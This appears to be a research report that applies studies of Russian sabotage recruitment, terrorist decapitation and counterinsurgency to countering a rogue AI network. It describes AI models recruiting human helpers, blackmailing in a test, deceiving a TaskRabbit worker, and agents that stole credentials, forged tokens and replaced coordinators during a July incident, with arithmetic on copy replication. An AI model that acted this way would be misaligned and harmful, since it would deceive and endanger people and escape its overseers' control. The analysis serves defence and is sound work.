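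Recruiters often begin with small jobs. Members of one network in Poland put up posters for a few dollars, then hid cameras beside railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine. A Polish court convicted 14 people in December 2023. Lithuanian prosecutors said recruiters promised two Ukrainian teenagers €10,000 and a BMW for a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024.

The fire at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, in March 2024 shows how much control the employer gives up. The warehouse held goods bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer, had contacted a Telegram account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Earl and an associate, Jake Reeves, found other men to start the fire. One of them left a knife with his DNA on it at the scene. Whoever ran the Telegram account then complained that Earl had acted without approval and said they could not pay for the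 job. Earl and Reeves knew whom they were working for, and both admitted national security offences. The men who went to the warehouse faced ordinary arson charges. Earl received 17 years in prison.

Many of these helpers are caught. Polish officials said in October 2025 that they had detained 55 people suspected of working for Russian intelligence. The share caught is unknown, because most cases become known through arrests, and a fire whose cause is never established isn't counted. Some helpers escape, such as the two men Poland accused of blowing up a railway line in November 2025, who had reached Belarus before investigators named them. The officers who give the orders usually remain in Russia, out of reach of European police.

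The recruiters Hegghammer studied avoided the internet because they needed people they could trust with secrets. Russia can recruit online because it accepts poor work and frequent arrests. This gets it cheap disruption, but it could not run a safe house for a year with people recruited this way.

### When the recruiter is an AI

We can still only infer how a rogue AI would recruit, but its approach seems likely to be closer to the Russian method than to the Saudi one, because it could hold thousands of conversations at once and would never have to meet anyone. An undercover officer who infiltrated al-Qaeda's Saudi branch could have led police to a house full of people, whereas one who took a job from an AI would learn only an account name, a means of payment and whatever the task revealed.

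The AI would still need to know that the work had been done. A helper could take the money and disappear, so the AI would ask for a photograph or a tracking number, or hold back payment until it had one. Records like these made Zawahiri's cell vulnerable. The AI would also struggle to screen helpers, since it could meet them only online, where signs of trustworthiness are hard to verify. The police could run software that posed as a thousand willing helpers, and the AI would have trouble telling them from real ones.

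Approaching so many people also leaves evidence. Suppose one stranger in 200 accepts a dubious job and one in 50 reports the offer. Hiring ten people would then take 2,000 approaches and produce 40 reports. An investigator who received all 40 would see a pattern, but the offers would look like ordinary scams if the reports were spread across a dozen apps.

*Membership matters* (Gates, 2017) notes that rebel groups that force people to join keep them at least as well as groups of volunteers do. An AI could not beat or imprison a helper, but it could threaten them by message. In a test that Anthropic published in June 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 learned that a fictional executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options. Blackmail might drive a helper to the police, particularly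 one who had done nothing illegal.

AI systems have already hired people, with permission. In an early test in 2023, GPT-4, guided by human testers, told a worker on the site TaskRabbit that it had a visual impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. RentAHuman, a website that lets AI agents hire people for errands, opened in February 2026. Tens of thousands of people offered their services within days, but there was much less demand for them. A Wired reporter who signed up earned nothing in two days, and the tasks he found were mostly publicity for AI companies. In April, Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The agent advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people, and it did not always mention at the start that it was an AI. In these cases, AI systems managed the practical side of hiring, but humans supplied the money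 and the legal identity, so it remains unproven that an AI could keep such an arrangement secret.

AI systems are also persuasive in experiments. In a study of nearly 77,000 British participants, published in Science in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that conversations with 19 models changed participants' political opinions. Training the models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, though often less accurate. In a smaller study of online debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was given basic personal details about its opponents and was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time when there was a difference between them. However, agreeing with a statement about taxes on a survey is much easier than collecting a parcel for a stranger, and neither study asked participants to do anything risky.

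A few people have gone much further for a chatbot. In September 2025, Adele Lopez described on the forum LessWrong how a chatbot persona had urged users to post manifestos, along with text meant to bring out the same persona in other people's conversations. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its chatbot Gemini sent him to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a robot body for Gemini. No truck came, and he later took his own life. Google says Gemini told him that it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

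There is no evidence that any of these chatbots was pursuing a plan of its own. The people most affected were often isolated or unwell, which makes them easy to harm but unreliable as helpers. Still, these cases complicate Weinstein's account, because Gavalas was neither seeking quick money nor a member of any movement. An AI with no money and no shared history with anyone might find committed helpers through attachment alone, but too few cases are known to say how often this would work.

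Most helpers would probably be ordinary employees. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an AI agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand it decisions they never meant to give up. An office worker who approves whatever the purchasing agent requests could end up acting for a rogue AI without ever agreeing to work for it.

### Making helpers harder to hire

**Checks on gig and payment platforms** would target clients who cannot prove their identity. Many gig sites check workers' identities more carefully than clients', so they would need to extend their existing checks to clients. A spending threshold, which would work for cloud computing, is less useful here because paying someone to post a leaflet costs only a few dollars. It would be better to base checks on the type of task, with sites asking for proof of identity from anyone who wants a worker to open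 an account, receive equipment or pass an identity test on their behalf. This would inconvenience relatively few honest clients. It would also push some recruitment onto messaging apps, where Russia already does its hiring and where platforms have less information about what is being bought. A verified person could also rent out an account, though the AI would have to recruit that person first.

**Telling people that a client is an AI** is already a legal duty in some places. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make AI systems that deal directly with people disclose that they are AI, unless it is obvious. A rogue AI would not comply, so the duty would help more if it applied to marketplaces, which can often tell that software is operating an account and could label it themselves. Labels may not make people much more cautious, though. Gallegos and colleagues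 found in 2025 that telling Americans an AI had written a policy argument did not make it less persuasive. Labels may be most useful to investigators, who could ask a marketplace which jobs had come from software.

**Warnings to likely recruits** cost little, and governments fighting Russian sabotage already use them. Germany's federal police ran a campaign in 2025 telling people not to become "disposable agents", and Ukraine's security service sends officers into schools. No published trial shows whether either has prevented an attack. Requests to set fires or install cameras near railways are easy to recognise as suspicious, but an AI might ask someone to rent a storage unit, and a warning against that would alarm thousands of people renting one for ordinary reasons. Simpler advice would be to refuse any job that involves lending one's name, bank account or home internet connection to a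 stranger, which would also protect people from ordinary fraud. When someone is attached to a chatbot, its developer is better placed to intervene than the police, since it can interrupt the conversation when the chatbot starts giving them errands.

**Leniency for helpers who come forward** has a precedent in Ukraine. Its criminal code exempts a citizen who accepted a task from a foreign state from liability if he has done nothing to carry it out and voluntarily reports the contact. A similar rule for people hired by an AI could also cover harmless tasks they had already completed. Someone who installed a computer for the AI in a spare room may be the only person who knows where it is, and the threat of prosecution would discourage him from reporting it. The rule should not cover serious damage, or helpers could commit arson for pay and escape punishment by confessing afterwards.

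Like most of the Russian recruits, a helper who came forward would know little about the employer. The helper's phone would be more useful, because it would hold messages, payment details and delivery addresses. Investigators might also want the helper to stay in contact with the AI for a few weeks and pass on each new request. In the Liberian experiment, the men who were still expecting money stayed furthest from the recruiters, so a reward paid in monthly instalments might keep a helper cooperating longer than a single payment. Nobody has tried this with people working for an AI.

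## Removing leaders, or the nearest thing an AI network has

A hired helper can tell the police little about whoever gives the orders, so governments also try to weaken or end an organisation by killing, capturing or disabling its leaders, a tactic called decapitation. The United States and Israel have used it heavily, and researchers still disagree about how well it works. If a network of rogue AI agents depended on a single agent or server, a defender could stop the network without finding every copy. But software may have no part as hard to replace as a guerrilla commander.

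### Three studies, three comparisons

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, published the best-known sceptical study in 2009. It covers 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which one of 96 groups lost a leader or another senior figure to arrest or killing. Jordan counted a removal as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. Only 17% succeeded, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) reports Jordan's finding that 70% of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed, a higher rate than among groups that lost them. Jordan concluded that removing leaders can prolong a group's life.

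The 17% figure may make decapitation look less effective than it is. The average group in the data lost leaders about three times, but a group can collapse only once. If each collapse counts as a success for only one removal, the success rate could not have exceeded 32% even if all 96 groups had collapsed. The comparison between groups is also unreliable, because a group that lasts for decades has many chances to lose a leader. A group that falls apart in its first year gives the police little time to find its leader, so it will probably be recorded as having collapsed without losing one. Long survival may therefore make decapitation more likely, and the comparison would then make decapitation appear to prolong survival.

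Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), dealt with this by estimating how likely a group was to end in each year of its life. The sample was 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, each of which had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not, depending on how long Price assumed the effect lasted. Young groups suffered most. Losing a leader in its first year made a group more than eight times as likely to end. The effect halved after ten years, and Price writes that it may disappear after about twenty. (Price's formula still gives about double the risk at that age, so the caution presumably reflects a wide margin of error.)

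The end usually came slowly. Only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objects that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the decline. Badly run groups may also be more likely both to lose their leaders and to fail. Price partly addresses this second problem by finding that groups whose leaders died from illness or accidents, which should have little to do with how well a group is run, were 2.5 times as likely to end as other groups. But this result rests on about a dozen deaths and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

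*Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) compares successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. Governments often strike when a war is already turning, which makes it hard to tell what the strike achieved. But once they strike, whether the leader survives depends a good deal on luck. In one of Johnston's examples, agents poisoned the coffee of Pancho Villa, the Mexican rebel whom the American army hunted in 1916. He reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill.

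Johnston found 118 attempts to remove leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of the attempts succeeded. In years when an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when attempts failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, since only about 9% of the campaigns ended in a typical year. The 27-point estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 12 to 43 points. Johnston found no clear evidence that failed attempts made things worse.

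Whether an attempt succeeds may be less random than this design requires. Johnston checked that successful and failed attempts took place in countries with broadly similar wealth, political systems, armies and terrain, but none of these measures describes the insurgents. A disciplined group probably guards its leader better and also lasts longer, so the failed attempts may include a larger share of disciplined groups, which would exaggerate the benefit of removing a leader.

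The studies reach different answers largely because they make different comparisons. Jordan asked whether groups that lose leaders collapse more often than groups that keep them. Price asked whether losing a leader makes a group of a given age more likely to end. Johnston asked how much better a government does when an attempt to remove a leader succeeds than when it fails. A defender deciding whether to strike at all needs a comparison with groups that nobody attacked, which Jordan complains is missing from Johnston's main analysis. In a second analysis, which he calls more speculative, Johnston matched years with attempts to similar years without any and found that success raised the chance of the war ending by 28 percentage points. Price's and Johnston's methods handle the worst source of bias better than a simple count of collapses does, so the evidence favours some benefit from removing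 a top leader, though probably a smaller one than their headline figures suggest.

### Which groups survive

In Jordan's 2009 data, removing a leader broke up 54% of groups with fewer than 25 members but only 9% of those with more than 10,000. Nearly a third of groups under ten years old dissolved, while no group aged forty or more did. Price also found that older groups were harder to destroy, but found that size made no difference. Jordan and Price disagree most about religious groups. Fewer than 5% of those in Jordan's data fell apart after losing a leader, whereas Price found them almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end. Johnston's results on age differ from both, since removing leaders may have had a larger effect in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years. Jordan suspects the difference arises because Johnston put all the older campaigns into one category.

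Jordan argues that some groups survive the loss of a leader because they have rules and offices that outlast any one person, and neighbours who supply money, recruits and shelter. Her 2019 book adds ideology as a third source of resilience and extends the data to 1,276 cases between 1970 and 2016. According to *Leadership Decapitation*, Miller's 2023 review of the book, Hamas had survived 81 attempts on its leadership, which Jordan attributes partly to its bureaucracy and social services. Supporters of decapitation often cite Peru's Shining Path, which declined after police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. Jordan attributes the decline more to the group's weak organisation and loss of local support.

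Al-Qaeda in Iraq may have gained from losing its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, whom American aircraft killed in June 2006. In *No Silver Bullets*, a roundtable on Jordan's book introduced by Tankel, the military scholar Craig Whiteside argues that his death rid the group of a controversial foreigner and pushed it to settle how it would choose its leaders. From then on, a leader's legitimacy came from his post rather than from who he was. After Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in an American raid in 2019, the group announced a successor without revealing his real name, and none of its foreign branches broke away.

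Whiteside also shows how poor the figures on violence can be. Jordan's book cites the Global Terrorism Database's count of five attacks by the group in 2006. Whiteside collected 1,104 statements that the group released that year, and more than 90% of them claimed at least one attack. Johnston measured insurgent attacks with the same database, so his finding that attacks fell after a successful strike deserves less trust than his findings about how wars ended.

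### When removing a leader raises violence

Price expects decapitation to work less well against groups that exist for profit, because money can attract a new leader more easily than a cause can. Mexico became a test of this from December 2006, when its government made a priority of killing or capturing the heads of drug cartels. Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, compared places where a leader was killed or captured with similar places where none was. Killings linked to the drug trade rose, mostly during the first six months, and so did murders of people outside the trade. Removing lieutenants raised violence mainly along trafficking routes. Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2018), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, found a large and lasting rise in murders where police had captured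 a leader, and a smaller one elsewhere in the cartel's territory.

When a cartel loses its leader, lieutenants fight over who will take charge, and rival cartels attack while the group is weak. In July 2024, American authorities arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, after the son of another founder apparently delivered him to them. Two months later, factions loyal to the two families went to war, and well over a thousand people died within a year.

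These results don't necessarily contradict Price, who measured whether a group ended, not how many people died. A cartel that splits into three warring gangs has arguably ended. A defender against a rogue AI should therefore decide in advance whether success means ending the network or reducing the harm it does. Agents that lost their coordinator might have no reason to fight one another for territory, but they might also lose whatever had restrained the most reckless ones.

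### Closing websites that sell attacks

Police operations against criminal websites are a closer test, because these sites are partly software that their owners can copy. Booters, for example, are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, often for a few tens of dollars a month. The attacks flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Many customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Researchers count the attacks with decoy servers that record booters' attempts to bounce traffic off them, so they know more about booters' weekly activity than anyone knows about an insurgency's.

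*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of these counts. When police closed a single booter, attacks fell but soon rose again. Well-publicised trials had no consistent effect. Broader measures had longer-lasting effects. After the website HackForums closed its section for booter advertisements in 2016, attacks worldwide stayed lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018, an FBI operation that combined arrests with the seizure of 15 sites cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

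Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022 and seized sites in two waves. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, as did all of those seized in the second, typically within two days. The returning sites had lost 80 to 90% of their visitors. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, but the second hardly reduced them. From all the data, Vu and colleagues concluded that the effect lasted about six weeks at most, though some operators decided to leave the business.

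Much of what the police seized was web addresses. An operator who still had the software could put the site back up under a new address, and customers of a site that stayed closed could use a competitor. The booters seem to have been hurt most by losing visitors, which would not affect rogue AI agents because they would have no customers. The closure of the HackForums section is more encouraging because it suggests that removing something many sellers shared can do more than removing one seller, although it is a single case.

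### What could count as a leader

Price argues that removing a leader works only if the leader matters to the group and is hard to replace. We can only infer whether any part of a hidden AI network would meet both conditions, but the July attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence.

The most obvious candidate for a leader is a coordinating agent. The agent that founded the July message board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed much of the research into cheating. The handover shows that one agent could take over from another by reading a file. The successor's main advantage was a budget that let it keep running, whereas the leader of a human movement may need years to earn the same authority. But the founder was still running and had time to write up its findings, so the episode does not show how a sudden loss would have affected the network.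 It also does not show that the coordinator commanded the attack, and a different agent opened the way into Hugging Face.

Something closer to decapitation happened by accident early on 12 July, when the most important coordinators stopped running. Activity on the board then declined. The loss of leaders may have caused this, but so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time that nobody can separate its effect from that of the loss of numbers. The survivors could still do damage. OpenAI reports that later that day an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from someone's Hugging Face account. On 13 July, agents broke into OpenAI's package store by a new route and obtained the key used to sign its administrator credentials.

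The message board probably mattered more than any single agent, since it held the group's tools and memory, but it was easy to replace. The first board vanished in early July when OpenAI replaced the package store after an outage, and within days agents had built a second one from a different feature of the same software. The agents had lost all the old messages, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. Losing a board would set agents back more if it held months of work with no copy elsewhere. Defenders could also plant messages on a board to discredit a coordinator, unless the agents checked signatures, as those in July learned to do. Discrediting a coordinator might serve as well as removing it, since Price found that groups whose leaders resigned or lost a power struggle were also more likely to end.

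The original weights would matter a great deal while no other copies existed. Every agent running on a model inside a developer's own systems depends on weights that the developer controls. OpenAI used this advantage in July, when it locked the weights away and then stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Once complete copies are running elsewhere, the network is closest to a human movement in which every recruit has the founder's full knowledge, and deleting the original would not stop the other copies.

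Passwords and keys still work after someone copies them, so a server that holds credentials is less like a headquarters than it looks. The agents that regained administrator rights at OpenAI on 19 July used a key that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI notes that they didn't need a permanent foothold because they could produce new credentials whenever they wanted. Replacing the key would have disabled every stolen copy, while wiping the server where it was first stolen would have left those copies working.

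A payment account may be the best target if an AI has only one and opened it with a borrowed identity. To replace it, the AI would need another person's help or another successful deception, and every copy that relied on the account would soon be unable to pay for its hardware. An AI that expected this would spread its money over several accounts, which would protect it against a single closure but give investigators transfers between the accounts to trace.

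Of the five, the agent and the board are most like leaders and would be the easiest to replace. Defenders would probably gain more from attacking things the AI cannot make for itself, such as valid credentials and a verified identity. Because its leaders would be easy to replace, a rogue AI would resemble the Islamic State after 2006, in which any qualified man could fill the leader's post, more than a terrorist group built around a preacher.

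### How fast copies could replace themselves

Simple arithmetic shows why the speed of copying matters. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast a hidden AI would spread. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and the number doubles every ten days, growing about 7.2% a day, while defenders remove a fixed share of the copies each day after that day's growth.

| What defenders do | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
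|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,000 | 512,000 |
| Remove 5% a day | 1,720 | 5,060 |
| Remove 8% a day | 660 | 280 |
| Remove 20% a day | 10 | None |
| Remove 90% once, then nothing | 800 | 51,200 |
| Remove 90% once, then 5% a day | 170 | 510 |

The network shrinks only if more than 6.7% of its copies are removed each day. If 5% are removed, it still grows by 1.8% a day. If 8% are removed, the number of copies halves about every 49 days, so getting from 1,000 to one would take well over a year. A team that removed 6% a day would do almost as much work as one that removed 8%, but the network would keep growing.

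After a single strike on 90% of the copies, the network would be back to its old size in only about 33 days. If the strike destroyed 99%, recovery would take about 66 days. A strike is much more effective if steady removal follows it. Removing 5% of the copies a day would fail on its own, but after a 90% strike it would lengthen the recovery from about 33 days to about 128.

These results depend heavily on the doubling time. If the copies doubled every five days, defenders would have to remove nearly 13% a day to stop them growing, and the network would recover from a 90% strike in less than 17 days. Growth would also slow as the network ran short of money or usable machines. If defenders struck a network that had almost stopped growing for this reason, the survivors would have more room to grow and might multiply faster than before. Removal would probably get harder over time, because defenders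 would find the carelessly hidden copies first. If they cleaned a machine without repairing the flaw that let the AI in, another copy could return to it the next day.

There is a reason to act early against an AI network that differs from Price's. Human groups become harder to destroy with age partly because they develop rules for succession, but a network of copies could become harder to destroy simply by adding copies. If each copy has a 90% chance of being caught in a strike, independently of the others, the chance of catching all of them is about 35% for ten copies and roughly 1 in 38,000 for a hundred.

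### What identical copies have in common

The assumption that each copy has an independent chance of escaping may be too pessimistic, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. WannaCry, an ordinary computer worm that spread to more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, had such a shared weakness. Each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing any damage, and shut down if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, initially without realising that this would stop the worm, and most of the spread ended. Versions without this weakness appeared within days.

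Defenders who captured one copy of a rogue AI could run it on an isolated machine and test it thousands of times, which no interrogator can do with a prisoner. The tests might reveal a flaw in the software running the model, a habit in how it set up new servers, or a message that reliably made it identify itself. Other copies that used the same weights and software would probably share these weaknesses. Copies that had built up different notes and instructions might respond differently, so defenders would need to test a weakness on a few more copies before relying on it.

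A signature would be most useful against stolen weights the developer had never released. Any copy outside the developer's systems would be suspicious, and cloud companies could look for matching files. Altering or encrypting the file would defeat an exact match, though habits from training would be harder to remove. If the AI ran on a model that anyone can download, thousands of innocent users would have the same file and their agents might have the same habits, which brings back the problem of false alarms. Any one weakness would also do less damage to a network that mixed several models.

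Defenders who found a shared weakness would have a reason not to use it on the first copy they located. The other copies might notice and change whatever had exposed them, as the makers of later WannaCry versions did. If the copies already found were doing little harm, it could be better to wait until the defenders could reach nearly all the copies at once. But the network could grow during the wait, and one that doubled every ten days would be about 62% larger after a week.

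## Choosing between broad shutdowns and keeping public cooperation

Defenders who cannot find every copy of a rogue AI could shut down everything the copies might be using, such as a cloud region or a country's internet. An army that cannot tell rebels from villagers could similarly use force against everyone in a place or category. This is called indiscriminate force, as opposed to selective force, which targets identified individuals. Most scholars of insurgency think indiscriminate force backfires, although the evidence is less one-sided than their opinion.

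### Why indiscriminate force tends to fail

Kalyvas (2006) develops the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, beginning with the chapter "A Theory of Irregular War I". A threat changes people's behaviour only if obeying it makes them safer. Suppose soldiers arrest 20% of the villagers who help rebels and 1% of those who don't. Villagers are then much safer if they stay out of the war. If the soldiers instead shell the village and kill 5% of its people, whether or not they helped the rebels, staying out makes no one safer. Joining the rebels, who have weapons and hiding places, may even be safer.

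Selective force needs information from local people, who are unlikely to talk where the rebels could punish them for it. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Kalyvas therefore expects selective force where one side has strong but incomplete control, and indiscriminate force where it knows little. Siroky and Dzutsati found a similar pattern in Russia's North Caucasus, where indiscriminate force was more likely in forested districts and ethnically uniform ones. Berman and Matanock mention an exception in Israel, whose forces used selective force against Palestinian groups even in areas they did not control. Researchers attribute this to Israel's unusual ability to gather information and act on it.

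The historical evidence that indiscriminate force backfires may be weaker than it first appears. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, notes that one review cites at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which such force provoked more violence. But many accounts rely on victims who became insurgents and leave out those who stayed at home. Counts of insurgent groups can also mislead. After German troops destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo during the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74. The partisans had split their existing bands in half because large groups had become too dangerous, so the increase did not reflect a wave of recruits.

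### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Lyall studied a case in which chance largely decided which villages were shelled. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery at two bases in Chechnya fired on or near populated places 159 times. Soldiers at one base deliberately fired at random times and places to make it risky for rebels to move around. Most of the shelling from the other base was accidental or done by drunken soldiers. The shells hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range. Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, and counted rebel attacks in both during the 90 days before and the 90 days after the shelling.

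Attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall attributes the additional fall in the shelled villages, 24%, to the shelling. He estimates that it prevented about 81 attacks, which would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. The shelling killed at least 265 people.

Lyall suggests that villagers may have pressed the rebels to stop attacking from nearby, or that the shelling may have shown that the rebels could not protect anyone. The study counted attacks, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Attacks did not increase in villages near the shelled ones, so they had not simply moved there.

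The main objection is that Lyall's 90-day comparison would have missed delayed revenge. *Random or Retributive?* (Souleimanov and Siroky, 2016) used detailed accounts from Chechen villages and found that after random shelling, rebels struck back in the same area, but at least six months later. When Russian forces had deliberately punished a village, its avengers waited at least nine months and attacked elsewhere, to spare the village further punishment.

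Delayed revenge could also have distorted Lyall's baseline. The 73 settlements were shelled more than twice each on average. If revenge for one shelling came six months later, some of it could have fallen in the 90 days before the next shelling and raised the baseline count of attacks. However, Souleimanov and Siroky's evidence shows only when revenge came, not whether it outweighed the attacks that the shelling prevented.

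Brutality may also have had an unusually good chance of working in Chechnya. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey. Berman and Matanock cite research by Alexander Downes, who found that collective punishment works best when the rebels' potential supporters are few and the area is small. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II* describes a study of Chechnya by Yuri Zhukov, who argues that moderate repression provokes rebels while overwhelming repression suppresses them. A government is worst off in between, when it has angered people but left the rebels able to fight.

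### Bombed hamlets in Vietnam

Bombing in South Vietnam had the opposite effect from shelling in Chechnya. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, compared bombed hamlets with similar ones that were not bombed, and found that bombing systematically shifted control towards the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. According to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Aerial Bombing Ineffective for U.S. in Vietnam Conflict* (2011), they studied hamlets bombed in September 1969 and used the American military's five-point ratings of who controlled each hamlet.

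A comparison like this can mislead if pilots bombed hamlets that the government was already losing. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin avoid this problem by comparing hamlets whose security scores fell just on either side of a rounding cut-off. American planners fed the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a computer, which calculated a score between 1 and 5 and rounded it to a grade. A hamlet that scored 2.49 received a worse grade than one that scored 2.51, and the air force was more likely to bomb it.

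Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the probability that a village had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, a large effect given that the sample average was 38%. In a Cato Institute summary of the research, Dell and Querubin say they found no effect during a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them, which makes it more likely that the bombing was responsible. They also found a vicious circle in which bombing worsened security, which lowered the next score and made more bombing likely.

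The two Vietnam studies reached the same conclusion by different methods. The Chechen result shows that indiscriminate force can suppress attacks in one place for about three months, but it is weak evidence that such force wins wars.

### Civilian deaths and tips in Iraq

Most harm to civilians in Iraq was a side effect of fighting, and Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro (2012) tested whether it set back the side that caused it. They compared districts week by week from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did, except in Sunni areas, where the insurgents had the most support and the drop did not appear. In Afghanistan, Condra and others found that international forces suffered more attacks after causing civilian deaths, but they found no similar setback for the Taliban. In surveys, people in Taliban-dominated areas blamed foreign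 troops more for the deaths those troops caused than they blamed the Taliban for the deaths it caused, which may explain the difference.

Attacks could rise after such deaths because people want revenge or because they stop informing. The studies of aid and mobile phones had to assume that tips were the link. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021), by Andrew Shaver and Shapiro, measured tips directly, using declassified American records from Iraq. Civilians gave fewer tips after coalition forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did. This is the most direct evidence that a government loses information by harming civilians. It comes from one war in which people already had working tip lines, and it does not rule out revenge as a second cause of the attacks.

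Compensation may limit the damage. Daniel Silverman (2020) found that American forces in Iraq reduced insurgent violence by making condolence payments to civilians they had harmed.

### Whether governments won by serving civilians or coercing them

In a population-centric strategy, counterinsurgents try to win by protecting and serving civilians so that civilians cooperate and give them information. The US Army made this strategy official doctrine in 2006. Studies of villages and districts cannot show whether this strategy wins wars, so some researchers compare whole campaigns.

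In *Paths to Victory* (2013), Christopher Paul and colleagues at RAND examined 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. They set aside 12, including attempts to hold on to colonies, as poor guides to future wars. Governments won 28 of the other 59. Governments that relied overwhelmingly on force, an approach RAND calls the "iron fist", won 32% of the time (about 12 of 37 campaigns). Those that also or mainly addressed people's reasons for supporting the insurgents won 73% of the time (about 16 of 22).

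The sample is so small that reclassifying three of the 16 victories as defeats would lower the 73% to 59%. The analysts also knew who had won when they judged each government's conduct, and a government that is already winning can more easily treat civilians well. RAND's finding on tangible support also complicates the population-centric view. Every winning government cut the insurgents' tangible support, such as recruits, money and supplies, and this mattered more than whether the government was popular.

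Jacqueline Hazelton goes further in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021). She argues that governments won by making deals with rival elites, such as warlords and local politicians, who could supply fighters and information. They then used force to break the insurgents and to control civilians in order to cut off the rebels' supplies. Hazelton chose campaigns that admirers of the population-centric approach often cite. In Malaya, the British moved about half a million people, mostly ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages and rationed their food. In El Salvador, the army resisted most of the reforms its American backers wanted, and the government survived.

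Her cases are good evidence that a government can win without broad reform, but much weaker evidence that coercion causes victory. She counts all six of her main cases as successes, and many governments that lost were also brutal. El Salvador's war ended in a negotiated settlement, so calling it a success is debatable.

Dell and Querubin compare similar places in Vietnam under different strategies, which isn't possible with RAND's or Hazelton's cases. The US Army relied on overwhelming firepower, while the Marines in the neighbouring zone placed small units in villages and ran local development projects. Hamlets just on the Marines' side of the boundary suffered fewer attacks than those just on the Army's side, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. However, the two services also differed in other ways, and the evidence comes from only one boundary in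 one war.

None of this makes coercion permissible. Lyall calls the shelling of civilians morally abhorrent and a war crime, and says that his results do not endorse it. But his findings do weaken the argument for restraint on the grounds that cruelty never works. The case against shelling villages has to rest on the harm to the people living in them, even where insurgent attacks fall afterwards.

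### Three global options against a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines the most drastic measures. He assumes that an AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe, and considers what the United States could do quickly and alone. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably be better wherever defenders can identify the target.

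One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces when it explodes in space. The pulse can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a field near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a building with metal walls and no windows would reduce it about tenfold. Data centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

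The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. Defenders could attack the system that routes traffic between networks, but they would need to control nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of those companies are probably outside the United States. In January 2011, Egypt's government took nearly the whole country offline for five days by ordering internet providers to withdraw their routes, but no government has that kind of authority over the world's networks.

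Defenders could also disable the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its central servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so this would be easier to arrange. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also store the numbers itself and not need lookups. Physically disconnecting the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. Any of these methods would hinder an AI without removing it, and the people trying to remove it would have to coordinate without the internet.

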